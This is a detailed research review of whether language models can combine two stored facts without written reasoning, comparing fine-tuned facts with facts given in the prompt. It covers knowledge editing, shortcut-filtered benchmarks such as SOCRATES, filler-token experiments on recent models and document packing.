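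But the invented facts differ from real ones in how often, and in how many different ways, they appear in training. Hay appears in two single facts and, at most, one two-hop question, repeated in 30 wordings, whereas a well-known person such as John Lennon appears in many texts, as the subject of some facts and the object of others. Earlier work on small transformers had found that the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts affects whether a network learns to combine facts or just memorises the answers. Balesni and colleagues kept this ratio fixed, and acknowledge that it may have given the models too little pressure to learn the general method.

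Results with real facts give a stronger reason for caution. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions about pretrained facts without written reasoning, while the much older GPT-4 answered only 9.7%. In the reading guide *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026), one of Balesni's co-authors, calls recent work by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt "a notable update on past work". Some correct answers may come from shortcuts, but a score of 60% would be hard to reconcile with a general inability to combine stored facts. The fine-tuning results also come from different models, so they can't establish on their own how a newer model would handle newly taught facts.

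Fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole cause of the failure. Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch that learned about invented people during pretraining, and these models failed in much the same way. In both studies, each person appeared in a narrow range of texts, which may matter more than whether those texts were used in pretraining or fine-tuning.

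## What changes when the same facts are moved from the weights to the prompt?

To measure how much a fact's location matters, researchers can fine-tune a model on a set of documents, give the same documents to the original model in its prompt, and ask both the same questions. Comparing results from different experiments can't show this, because the models, facts and questions usually differ too. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran the same-document test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The model usually drew better inferences from documents in the prompt. The size of the advantage depended on the kind of inference, and a smaller model sometimes did better after fine-tuning.

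### The same documents in both places

Lampinen and colleagues used invented words in most of their documents, so that the model couldn't know the facts from pretraining. They built three main datasets:

- The reversal set contains 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening words. The test asks whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
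- The syllogism set contains 69 documents, each with two premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model should conclude that all troff are yomp.
- The semantic hierarchy contains 2,200 documents about 110 categories of animals and objects. Its structure comes from the real world but its words do not: dogs become "gruds", mammals become "abmes" and warm-blooded becomes "rony". If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony.

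Another experiment used an older dataset of invented celebrities to test whether a model that has read a name followed by a description can give the name when shown the description.

The syllogisms, and many of the questions about the hierarchy, are two-hop problems in which glon and abmes are the bridge entities. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to several candidate answers, so it couldn't write out its reasoning. For the hierarchy questions, they took the wrong candidates from facts about other categories. If the documents say that telk are zept, then "gruds are zept" can be a wrong candidate, and the model can't reject it just because the wording is unfamiliar.

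| Test | Advantage of the prompt over fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Celebrities, from description to name | Very large: near-perfect accuracy, against almost zero |
| Reversed comparisons | Noticeable but smaller |
| Syllogisms | Large |
| Hierarchy: reworded training facts | Small |
| Hierarchy: reversals and syllogisms | Larger |
| Hierarchy: categories with only one fact in the documents | Minimal |

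After fine-tuning on the celebrities, the model always favored names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever description it was given. This is the reversal curse again, and putting the same sentences in the prompt almost eliminated it.

Fine-tuning on the syllogisms raised accuracy above chance. This is consistent with the complete failure that Balesni and colleagues found, because each document here contained both premises, and Balesni and colleagues' Llama model also did better when two facts shared a document. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that association explains some of the correct answers. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may assign a higher probability to "All X include Z" because the words are associated. The same association gives wrong answers when "some" replaces "all", since two "some" premises don't support a conclusion.

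Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals in the hierarchy. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more plausible. A rich set of related facts can therefore support a conclusion that the model would not reach from one sentence. These facts also make the result harder to interpret, because the model may have reached the conclusion by association rather than by reversing the original statement.

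The prompt's advantage was smaller or absent in some other cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, the smaller model, did worse on some parts of the hierarchy, including the syllogisms, with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made Flash much less accurate when it worked from the prompt. Researchers who test models with invented words may therefore underestimate how well models use ordinary text in a prompt.

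The two conditions weren't perfectly matched. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only one document in eight, because many facts appeared more than once and long prompts caused interference. The shorter prompt was easier to search, but it could have lacked a fact that a question needed.

### Rules and remembered examples

The smaller model's results suggest that transformers do not automatically generalise better from a prompt, and an earlier experiment supports this. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether models classify new items by applying a rule or by comparing them with examples.

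Suppose that red squares and red circles are "dax", blue circles are "wug", and a model has to label a blue square. The simplest rule that fits the examples depends only on colour, so a model that follows it will always answer "wug". A model that instead judges by similarity to the examples will choose each label about half the time, because a blue square has the colour of a wug and the shape of a dax.

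Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on problems with this structure, using vectors in place of colours and shapes. They added a third label with its own examples, so that an even split between the first two could not be mistaken for random guessing. The transformers always followed the rule when the examples were in the training data, but split their answers evenly between the first two labels when the examples were in the prompt.

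A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule when the examples were in its prompt, now written as words for shapes and colours. A model with 1 billion parameters still relied almost entirely on similarity. Chan and colleagues did not test how the large model generalised from its weights, which would have required retraining it. They got a small transformer to apply rules to examples in its prompt by first training it on sequences that required doing so.

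Classifying shapes is a different task from combining two facts, but the experiment shows that how a model uses its prompt depends on what it learned earlier. Pretraining on language probably taught Gemini 1.5 Flash to draw inferences from documents in its prompt, and its smaller version may have learned this less well.

### Storing the conclusions

Lampinen and colleagues used the model's skill with prompts to improve the results of fine-tuning. They had a model draw inferences from the training documents, added these to the training data, and then fine-tuned on the larger set. They generated the inferences in two ways:

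1. The model received one sentence at a time and produced rewordings and reversals. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it could produce "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. The model received the whole training set, followed by one document from it, and wrote out what followed from that document in combination with the others.

Adding these inferences improved accuracy on all the main datasets, and in many cases the fine-tuned model then did better than the original model with the documents in its prompt. Adding them also helped Flash-8B.

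If the added data includes "gruds are rony", the fine-tuned model can answer the test question by recalling that one sentence, so a correct answer doesn't show that it learned to combine stored facts. The combining took place earlier, when both facts were in a prompt, and fine-tuning stored the result. The method also requires predicting which conclusions people will ask for. A bridge entity that is the object of 20 facts and the subject of 10 allows 200 two-hop conclusions from those 30 facts.

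Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) reached similar results with more natural material in *New News*. They wrote 75 plausible but invented news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and public events, with five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Of the six Qwen2.5 models they tested, the two smallest, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly even with the news in the prompt. The other four, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it.

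Rewording the news helped little in the 14-billion-parameter model. Self-QA worked better. In this procedure, the model wrote questions about a news item, answered them in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt, and then trained on the questions and answers without the item. Self-QA almost closed the gap for mathematics and coding in the larger models, but a gap remained for the other topics. As with the added inferences in Lampinen's experiment, some of the training questions may have resembled the test questions.

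The format of the training data made a large difference. When each training example began with the news item, followed by a question and answer, the models learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. It happens because the model can copy or work out the answer from the news item, which leaves little training signal to change the weights. As in Zhu's simplified network, the signal depends on how far the correct token's probability falls short of 1. If a model gives the answer a probability of 0.3 without the news and 0.98 with it, putting the news first cuts the signal from 0.7 to 0.02.

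Lampinen and colleagues also found that their added inferences helped more when they split the documents into sentences and trained on each sentence separately. Putting two facts in the same document can still help a model learn the connection between them if the first doesn't make the second predictable. For example, "Russ is married to Hay" doesn't help the model predict that Hay was born in Showing, so the model still has to learn Hay's birthplace.

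In most of Park's fine-tuning runs, the model got worse at answering with the news in its prompt as it got better at answering without it. The cause of this loss is unclear, but longer training often reversed it.

### Changing a fact the model already knows

Researchers studying knowledge editing made a related comparison in 2023. Editing methods change a stored fact by adjusting selected weights. They have to overcome the model's existing answer, a problem that does not arise with invented facts.

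Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, a set of questions about the consequences of edits. One question, "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", depends on a chain of two facts, that the prime minister is Boris Johnson and that his wife is Carrie Johnson. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the prime minister, the answer should change to Akshata Murty. The main test uses chains of two to four facts, with up to four edits that replace true facts with false ones.

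The main model was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Zhong and colleagues used only chains whose facts it could recall individually, and before any edits it answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. They then applied MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into the feed-forward networks of several layers. After the edits, GPT-J could recall 96.2% of the edited facts, and every fact in 91.3% of the chains, but it answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

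Written reasoning raised this only to 11.8%. ROME, an older method that edits one layer, had the best result with written reasoning, at 19.9%. But Balesni's fine-tuned models answered most two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps. The edits therefore probably produced facts that were less usable in general, and the low scores don't measure latent composition alone. Later work separates the possible causes more carefully. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), for example, tests edits to the first hop and the second hop separately.

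Zhong and colleagues proposed leaving the weights unchanged and keeping the edited facts in an external memory. Their system, MeLLo, has the model split a question into smaller ones and answer each provisionally. It then looks up the most relevant edited fact and puts it in the prompt so that the model can correct its answer. MeLLo did much better than editing the weights, but it changes more than where the facts are stored, because the model also writes out the intermediate answers.

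Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits and questions about what should change as a result. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. It affects two-hop questions in two ways:

- In "the profession of Prince's sibling", the edited fact is the first hop.
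- In "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records", the edited fact is the second hop, because Prince founded that label.

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods of editing weights on five language models, and a simple baseline that states the new fact in the prompt. The baseline scored best on the benchmark but still left much room for improvement. With either approach, the other fact in the chain stays in the weights, and the baseline also leaves the old version of the edited fact there. The comparison therefore shows that moving one fact to the prompt can help even when the model has to combine it with a stored one. The models are too old for the scores to indicate what current systems can do.

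### Training on recent events

Two newer studies used real events from after the models' pretraining, so there was no old answer to replace. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three older 7-billion-parameter models on four-option multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, where guessing would score 25%. The strongest model, an instruction-tuned Llama 2, scored 32.6% without help, 39.2% after further training on the text, and 75.3% when a search system put relevant passages in its prompt.

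The same model scored 88.4% after fine-tuning on questions and answers about the events. The training and test questions came from the same short passages, so a training question could have revealed a test answer. The higher score therefore may not mean that the model uses facts in its weights better than facts in its prompt.

There are also reasons to doubt the low score after training on the text alone. The researchers updated only part of the attention layers. They divided the text into 1,000-token chunks, but their general settings cut training sequences to 300 tokens, so the model may not have seen most of the material. They did not test the facts individually, so the model may have failed because it never learned them.

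*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test. Retrieval-augmented generation normally finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. In the parametric version, the system turns each passage into a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and adds them to the model while the model answers. If a question needs several passages, the system adds their adapters together.

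Tang and colleagues wrote one single-fact question and one multi-hop question about each of 300 news articles from 2025. They supplied the correct passages directly, so search errors could not affect the results. Qwen2.5 7B answered as follows:

| Where the passages were | Single-fact questions correct | Multi-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13.7% | 18.0% |
| In the adapters | 21.7% | 19.0% |
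| In the prompt | 74.0% | 65.7% |
| In both | 80.0% | 74.3% |

The adapters had stored few of the facts in a usable form, so the model had little to combine. The table's column for single facts shows this, and without it the results would look like a dramatic failure to combine stored facts. The training format may be part of the reason, because each example placed the passage before the question and answer, as in the examples that produced contextual shadowing. Tang and colleagues did not test this.

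Supplying the passages in both the prompt and the weights gave the best results. The adapters may help the model use the text, or they may simply give it practice at answering questions. To check, Tang and colleagues trained a single general adapter on 400 examples sampled from the material they had used to train the passage adapters. On HotpotQA, the general adapter raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B with passages in the prompt from 67.3% to 73.0%, while adapters made from the relevant passages raised it to 80.7%. Practice therefore explains only part of the gain in this case. On another set of multi-hop questions, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with the general adapter (47.3%) than with the specific ones (40.0%).

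Earlier studies had reported that adapters alone did better than passages in the prompt on several multi-hop tests. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to scoring. The earlier studies used F1, which measures word overlap between a response and the expected answer, and so penalises longer responses. When the expected answer was "her nose", a response with just those words scored 1.0, while a correct response that also explained the injury scored 0.33. When Tang and colleagues counted any response that contained the right answer as correct, adapters no longer had a consistent advantage.

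### Is the prompt just easier to search?

Moving a fact from the weights to the prompt also changes what surrounds it. The weights hold a vast number of facts from pretraining, while the prompt contains relatively few and often comes with an instruction to use them. The RippleEdits baseline states only the fact that has changed, and Tang's prompts contain only the passages that the question needs, so in both cases the researchers have already selected the relevant information for the model.

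Lampinen's experiment reduces this problem, because the prompt contained a whole dataset or a random part of it, without marking which sentences mattered for a given question. But the interference in long prompts suggests that some of the advantage would disappear if the prompt had to hold close to as many facts as the weights do.

However, the number of stored facts can't fully explain why models fail to combine them. GPT-J and Balesni's models recalled nearly all their new facts when asked about each one separately, even though the weights also stored everything else the models had learned.

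Part of the prompt's advantage may come from containing the bridge entity's name. Researchers could test this with a prompt that lists "Hay" among many other names but doesn't say who is married to whom. If the model then answered more two-hop questions about stored facts correctly, the improvement couldn't come from reading the facts in the prompt.

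## Can models combine facts they learned in pretraining?

Testing models on pretrained facts avoids the main weakness of the fine-tuning experiments, because models learned these facts from many texts during ordinary training. But researchers seldom know which facts appeared together in those texts, so a correct answer may come from a shortcut or a guess. Balesni and colleagues describe earlier results on real-world questions as mixed and hard to interpret.

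Tests designed to exclude these alternatives show that models combine some facts they learned in pretraining. The best models of 2024 usually succeeded at combining two facts linked by a country, but rarely succeeded when the link was a year. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, scored 60% on another such test.

### Right answers without the bridge entity

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. The question is an unfinished sentence that ends with "the country of", and the model has to complete it. Johansson was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted that year's Games, so the answer is the United States and the bridge entity is 1984. A model could get this right without the year in two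 ways:

- Johansson is American, so her name appears near "United States" in many documents. The model may have learned that association and use it whatever the question asks about her.
- "United States" is a common continuation of "the country of", so the model may produce it without using Johansson's name at all.

An association between the celebrity and the answer could affect many of the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used when they introduced the compositionality gap. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training corpus of more than four billion documents, for documents that contained both the celebrity and the answer to each question. They found at least one such document for 85% of the questions, and for every question in three of the 17 categories, including the capital of a celebrity's country.

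A shortcut is possible on 85% of the questions, but models probably used one less often, because one shared document among billions is unlikely to teach a model much. Still, a right answer to such a question is weak evidence of composition. A wrong answer is more informative, because the model failed even though a shortcut may have been available. If anything, Press and colleagues underestimated the gap.

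### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a new test, SOCRATES, from pairs of facts in the public database Wikidata. They used three kinds of filter:

1. They left out questions whose subject and answer have a well-known direct connection. For questions about where an event took place in someone's birth year, they required the host country to differ from the person's own country. The Johansson question would fail this check.
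2. They left out subjects whose names give away the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington when the bridge is a country. To find these, they asked two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone.
3. They left out every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their listed names, in six public corpora with about 4.8 billion different documents.

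The first two filters left about 100,000 questions, and the third reduced these to about 32,000. The researchers then removed the many questions that involved years, which left 7,232.

These filters deal with associations between subject and answer, but a model can still guess from the wording. Yang and colleagues therefore also asked each question with the subject removed, and excluded it for any model that still answered correctly. For example, Qwen2 72B correctly named Albert Einstein as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born, 1921. It also named Einstein when the question only said "in the year", so the question was excluded for that model. On a question about Ryan Cayabyab, born in 1954, it correctly named Linus Pauling as that year's chemistry laureate. It named other chemists when Cayabyab's name was removed, so this counted as a success. They also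 excluded responses that gave the bridge entity before the answer.

They tested 41 models. The table shows the share of two-hop questions that each of the two best models answered correctly, counting only questions for which the model knew both single facts.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
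| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as the intermediate answer. With equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. A single score for how well a model combines stored facts therefore means little unless readers know the mix of questions.

GPT-4o's overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. Telling a model to reason silently did not have this effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 6.1% when prompted to think step by step internally and to use the person's birth year. In 96% of the cases where it failed despite written reasoning, it had named the wrong bridge entity.

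The country result changed little under a stricter check. Yang and colleagues used Google Search to remove further questions whose subject and answer appeared together anywhere on the indexed web, and scores fell by an average of only 3% of their original value. This average covers only the five models that still had at least 30 usable questions. Another concern is that GPT-4o may link a name to a country when the two older models could not. That would make the first hop easier, but GPT-4o would still have to get from the country to, say, its national anthem without writing the country down.

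To measure the effect of shortcuts, the researchers also built a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but none of the safeguards. Models scored about three times as high on it. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, because removing every subject that shares a document with the answer also tends to remove famous people, and models may be worse at combining facts about obscure people even when they can recall each fact.

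### Unrelated facts linked by numbers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research dealt with shortcuts differently, by linking facts that people have little reason to mention together. In one question, he asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. To answer through a learned association, a model would have to connect Tesla with radon more strongly than with other elements.

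Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or the number of House seats a US state has. The next question uses that number and may ask for the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award such as a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. Other questions give a state or award year and ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

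Greenblatt took several precautions against guessing and shortcuts:

- Each type of question has many possible answers, so always choosing the most likely one would be right less than 5% of the time. The numbers in the middle of the chain also vary widely.
- No chain uses the same type of question twice, which rules out asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen.
- He avoided descriptions that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" is so common a way to refer to Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday is close to a one-hop question.

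Unlike Yang and colleagues, he did not search training corpora for the subject and the answer. The questions make shortcuts unlikely but do not rule them out.

The models had to answer immediately, and Greenblatt marked a response wrong if it began with anything other than the answer or a stock phrase such as "the answer is". He also tried adding filler tokens after the question, in the form of a count from 1 to 300. The filler is part of the prompt, so the model can't use it to write down the bridge entity, and the answer still comes from one forward pass. But the network processes every filler token, which gives it more positions in the text where it can compute something before answering, with the same number of layers.

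| Model | Two-hop questions correct, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. GPT-4, released in 2023, got only 9.7% right. Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, cites previous findings that models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler. In that post, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, a much smaller gain than on two-hop questions.

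GPT-4's score is close to GPT-4o's on the SOCRATES questions about years, where the bridge entity is also a number. This suggests that Gemini 3 Pro did well because it is a better model, not because Greenblatt's questions are much easier. But the comparison is rough because Greenblatt counted all questions, whereas Yang and colleagues counted only those for which a model knew both facts. Some of GPT-4's errors may therefore come from facts it didn't know.

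The choice of facts also affected the scores. Greenblatt tested a subset limited to questions that end with a state or an element, expecting those facts to be better known. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on this subset, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually accurate on facts about award winners, which the subset left out.

### Could Gemini have reasoned in secret?

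Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt accessed it through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, and wrote the start of its reply so that it would go straight to the answer. He showed it 20 solved examples, which made it reason less often, and marked a response wrong if OpenRouter returned any reasoning with it. But the model may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text. Greenblatt thinks there is a slightly less than 10% chance that something like this greatly inflated the scores. The unusual procedure may also have lowered Gemini's scores.

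He has some evidence against hidden reasoning. Gemini performed at or near chance on four-hop questions, which should have been much easier if it had been reasoning step by step. He also limited each reply to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and the scores changed little when he raised the limit. Opus 4 did not need this workaround, so hidden reasoning is not a concern for its score of 31%, which is only half of Gemini's.

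### The same questions with lookup tables

Greenblatt ran a control that separates the difficulty of recalling facts from the difficulty of following a chain. He gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible entry. The table for physics laureates, for example, began with "1901: Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The model still had to answer immediately, but every fact it needed was in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than three-quarters of the four-hop questions.

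Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the questions about single facts, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could write out its reasoning. Yet it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to recall the facts and answer immediately. So it could recall the individual facts and follow a chain of facts given in the prompt, but when it had to answer immediately, it often failed to use one recalled fact to recall another.

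The tables included all the irrelevant entries, so Greenblatt had not picked out the relevant facts for the model, whereas researchers had done so in some earlier comparisons between prompts and weights. But besides moving the facts into the prompt, the tables turn the task into matching strings of text, which Greenblatt describes as a simple algorithmic task that needs no knowledge. The control shows that Opus 4.5 can chain lookups in one pass, but the model may use different machinery to follow links in a table than to follow links in memory.

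A related experiment shows that recalling facts in sequence is much harder for models than recalling them independently. Greenblatt asked models for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. He then asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. The extra step requires only a fact that the models know well, but accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini. The sums in the second set included no atomic numbers, so the two sets are not identical, but Greenblatt found that the different kinds of sum were about equally hard.

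### A model from September 2026

Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions he wrote himself. He told both models to answer without reasoning and ran each question at least 20 times. Each model gave 540 responses, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them.

Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question, and often far better. One question was to name the best-known physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the English word for the grain in sake. Astra scored 100% on it, while Sol scored 0%. Another was to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 30%.

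Because Subramani invented the questions, the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. But he had no systematic guard against guessing. Few surnames have more than a dozen letters, so the answer to the Belgrade question is almost certainly one of the first dozen elements, and a guess is fairly likely to be right. Lucky guesses could explain some of Sol's correct answers but not Astra's perfect score. Subramani calls the study unsystematic, and accuracy on 24 hand-picked questions can't be compared with Greenblatt's figures.

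He suggests that Astra may do better because it passes its internal state through the same layers more than once, so it can retrieve facts stored in early layers on a later pass. It is uncertain whether Astra works this way. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that the journalist who reported it may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one.

### Does it help to have seen the facts together?

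A model might combine facts better if they appeared together in its training data, even if it never learned to associate the subject directly with the answer. Yang and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their results for countries. Pretraining texts may often mention facts about a country together, or use them in combination, which would give models practice in getting from one fact to another. They stress that nobody has tested this for pretraining. Such practice would not be a shortcut if the model could then combine facts about a new subject.

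Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested whether reading separate documents in one training sequence makes a model better at using them together later. Developers usually train language models on long sequences that contain several documents, a practice called packing. Each token can attend to earlier documents in the sequence unless the developers prevent it.

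The researchers continued training three small models on Wikipedia articles from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some models read one article per sequence, while others read two to ten. Each question in these datasets comes with a list of relevant articles and distractors. The researchers drew each group of articles from one such list and formed new groups at the start of each pass through the data. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions without the articles. The models first wrote out the titles and contents of the articles they recalled, then answered. This is written reasoning from stored facts, although the paper calls it latent reasoning.

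Gemma 2 2B gave these results on HotpotQA:

| Articles per sequence | Correct answers | Wrong content for a correctly recalled title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 64.6% | 13.4% |
| 8 | 62.1% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 47.4% |

Llama 3.2 3B gained more. With six articles per sequence, its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 67.5% on HotpotQA and from 62.3% to 79.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

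Prato and colleagues attribute the gain to attention between documents, which they think teaches a model to represent each article in relation to others. When they blocked this attention, packing two articles together gave Gemma little or no advantage. The gain also disappeared when the same two articles stayed together throughout training. Gemma's accuracy was then 57.0%, slightly below its score with no packing. They suggest that a model trained this way may struggle to recall an article outside its usual context.

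Putting the two relevant articles in the same sequence doesn't seem to be enough for a model to combine their facts. If a question comes with ten articles and the researchers pair them at random, the two relevant ones share a sequence in only one pass out of nine. With ten articles per sequence, they are always together, yet Gemma did worst in that condition.

Extra training may explain part of the benefit of packing. Training ran until each model's loss stopped improving, and Gemma trained on about 1.6 million articles without packing, 1.9 million in pairs and 2.8 million in groups of four. Blocking attention between articles brought the number back to roughly the unpacked level, so that test can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of extra training. Packing also made the models better at choosing which articles to recall, so the higher accuracy may come from better recall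 rather than better combining of facts.

The clearest evidence that a model can combine facts that never appeared together in its training data comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers released its training sequences in order, along with snapshots of the model during training. Yang and colleagues checked these sequences and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same sequence. The two facts needed to answer each question can't have appeared in the same sequence, since one includes the subject and the other includes the answer.

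This left 110 questions for which OLMo knew each fact at some point in training and showed no sign of guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly in at least one of 557 training snapshots, though the finished model may have answered fewer. In 12 of the 13 cases, it succeeded only after learning both single facts. For example, it learned to name the Philippine national anthem, "Lupang Hinirang", when asked for the anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. A model can combine two facts without having read them together, although OLMo rarely did. Outside researchers can't run the same check on Gemini 3 Pro or Opus 4, because their developers have not released the training data.

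## Can models combine a fact in the prompt with one they have stored?

Models can combine a fact in the prompt with one in their weights, but less reliably than they combine two facts in the prompt. They sometimes fail because they don't use a stored fact that they can recall when asked directly, and sometimes because the prompt contradicts a stored fact.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. The models answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt among 16 decoy chains, but only 37–64% when they had to recall both facts, even though they knew each one. The paper did not test chains split between the prompt and memory, but it did test chains whose facts were all in both. On six-hop chains, accuracy was then 36–71%, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from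 memory alone. Stored facts may therefore help even when the prompt repeats them. But the prompt-only test replaced real names with invented ones, which may have made it harder for reasons other than the lack of stored facts.

### What each order requires

When a model is asked where Russ's spouse was born and the prompt contains "Russ is married to Hay", it can recall the birthplace starting from the written word "Hay". If the prompt contains only "Hay was born in Showing", the model has to recall internally that Russ's spouse is Hay before it can match Hay to the text. The match can fail if the representation it builds from "Russ's spouse" is too different from the one it builds from the written word "Hay".

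The model may have an easier route when the first hop is stored. When it reads "Hay", it could recall that Hay is married to Russ, then match "Russ" with the name in the question. The reversal curse limits this route to facts the model has learned in both directions.

Guessing is also easier when the first hop is stored, because the answer is in the prompt. A model can output "Showing" by repeating the only town in the text, without having stored any fact about Russ. Tests that use a stored first hop need competing facts in the prompt to rule this out.

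### A stored first hop

In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model, to judge whether statements such as "A whale has a belly button" are true. RoBERTa reads its input in both directions and here outputs only that judgement. The prompt contains the rule that mammals have belly buttons, but the fact that a whale is a mammal has to come from the weights.

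The prompt also contained distractors, such as the statement that fish don't have belly buttons, so the model had to work out which rule applied. Half the test statements were false, and their subjects and objects did not appear in the training examples.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The category fact and the rule | 99.7% |
| The rule, with the category fact left to memory | 88.8% |
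| Neither | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model could already judge some of the statements without the rule. Adding the rule raised accuracy by almost 24 points, even though the prompt didn't say that a whale is a mammal.

Talmor and colleagues then checked whether missing knowledge explained the remaining errors. They asked the model to judge the category facts alone, such as whether a whale is a mammal and whether a whale is a fish. The model's accuracy on the main question was 99.7% when it got all the relevant category facts right, 70.0% when it got only some right, and 13.0% when it got them all wrong.

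The last figure, 13.0%, is strong evidence that the model was using its stored facts, because it means that wrong stored facts usually led to the wrong conclusion. For example, a model that has stored "a whale is a fish" will apply the rule about fish and answer that whales have no belly button. If the model had not used its stored facts, wrong category facts would have made no difference, and if they had only made its answers random, accuracy should have been near 50%. When the researchers added the correct category facts to the prompt wherever the model had them wrong, overall accuracy rose from 88.8% to 98.3%.

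But the model might have stored an answer about whales and belly buttons, and that answer could be wrong in the same cases as the category facts. Talmor and colleagues ruled this out by using invented properties, such as being "group-1", that the model could not have learned about. Accuracy was 95.0% when the stored facts all supported the right answer and 7.1% when they all supported the wrong one.

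Training strongly affected whether the model used its memory at all. The researchers left the category facts out of half the training examples. When they didn't do this, the model always answered "false" if the prompt lacked a necessary category fact, as if anything missing from the prompt were untrue. But some ability to combine the two sources appeared without direct practice. The researchers trained another copy of RoBERTa on two separate tasks, recalling facts and reasoning from statements in the prompt. Its accuracy on questions like the belly-button one rose from 65.4% to 79.1% when the prompt included the rule.

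This test is easier than an open two-hop question. The statement about the whale supplies both ends of the chain, so the model only has to check whether they connect. The prompt also names the bridge, "mammal", among a few alternatives. An older network with pretrained word vectors but no pretrained language model improved from 61.3% to 76.1% when given the rule. For some questions, it may be enough that "whale" is closer in meaning to "mammal" than to "fish".

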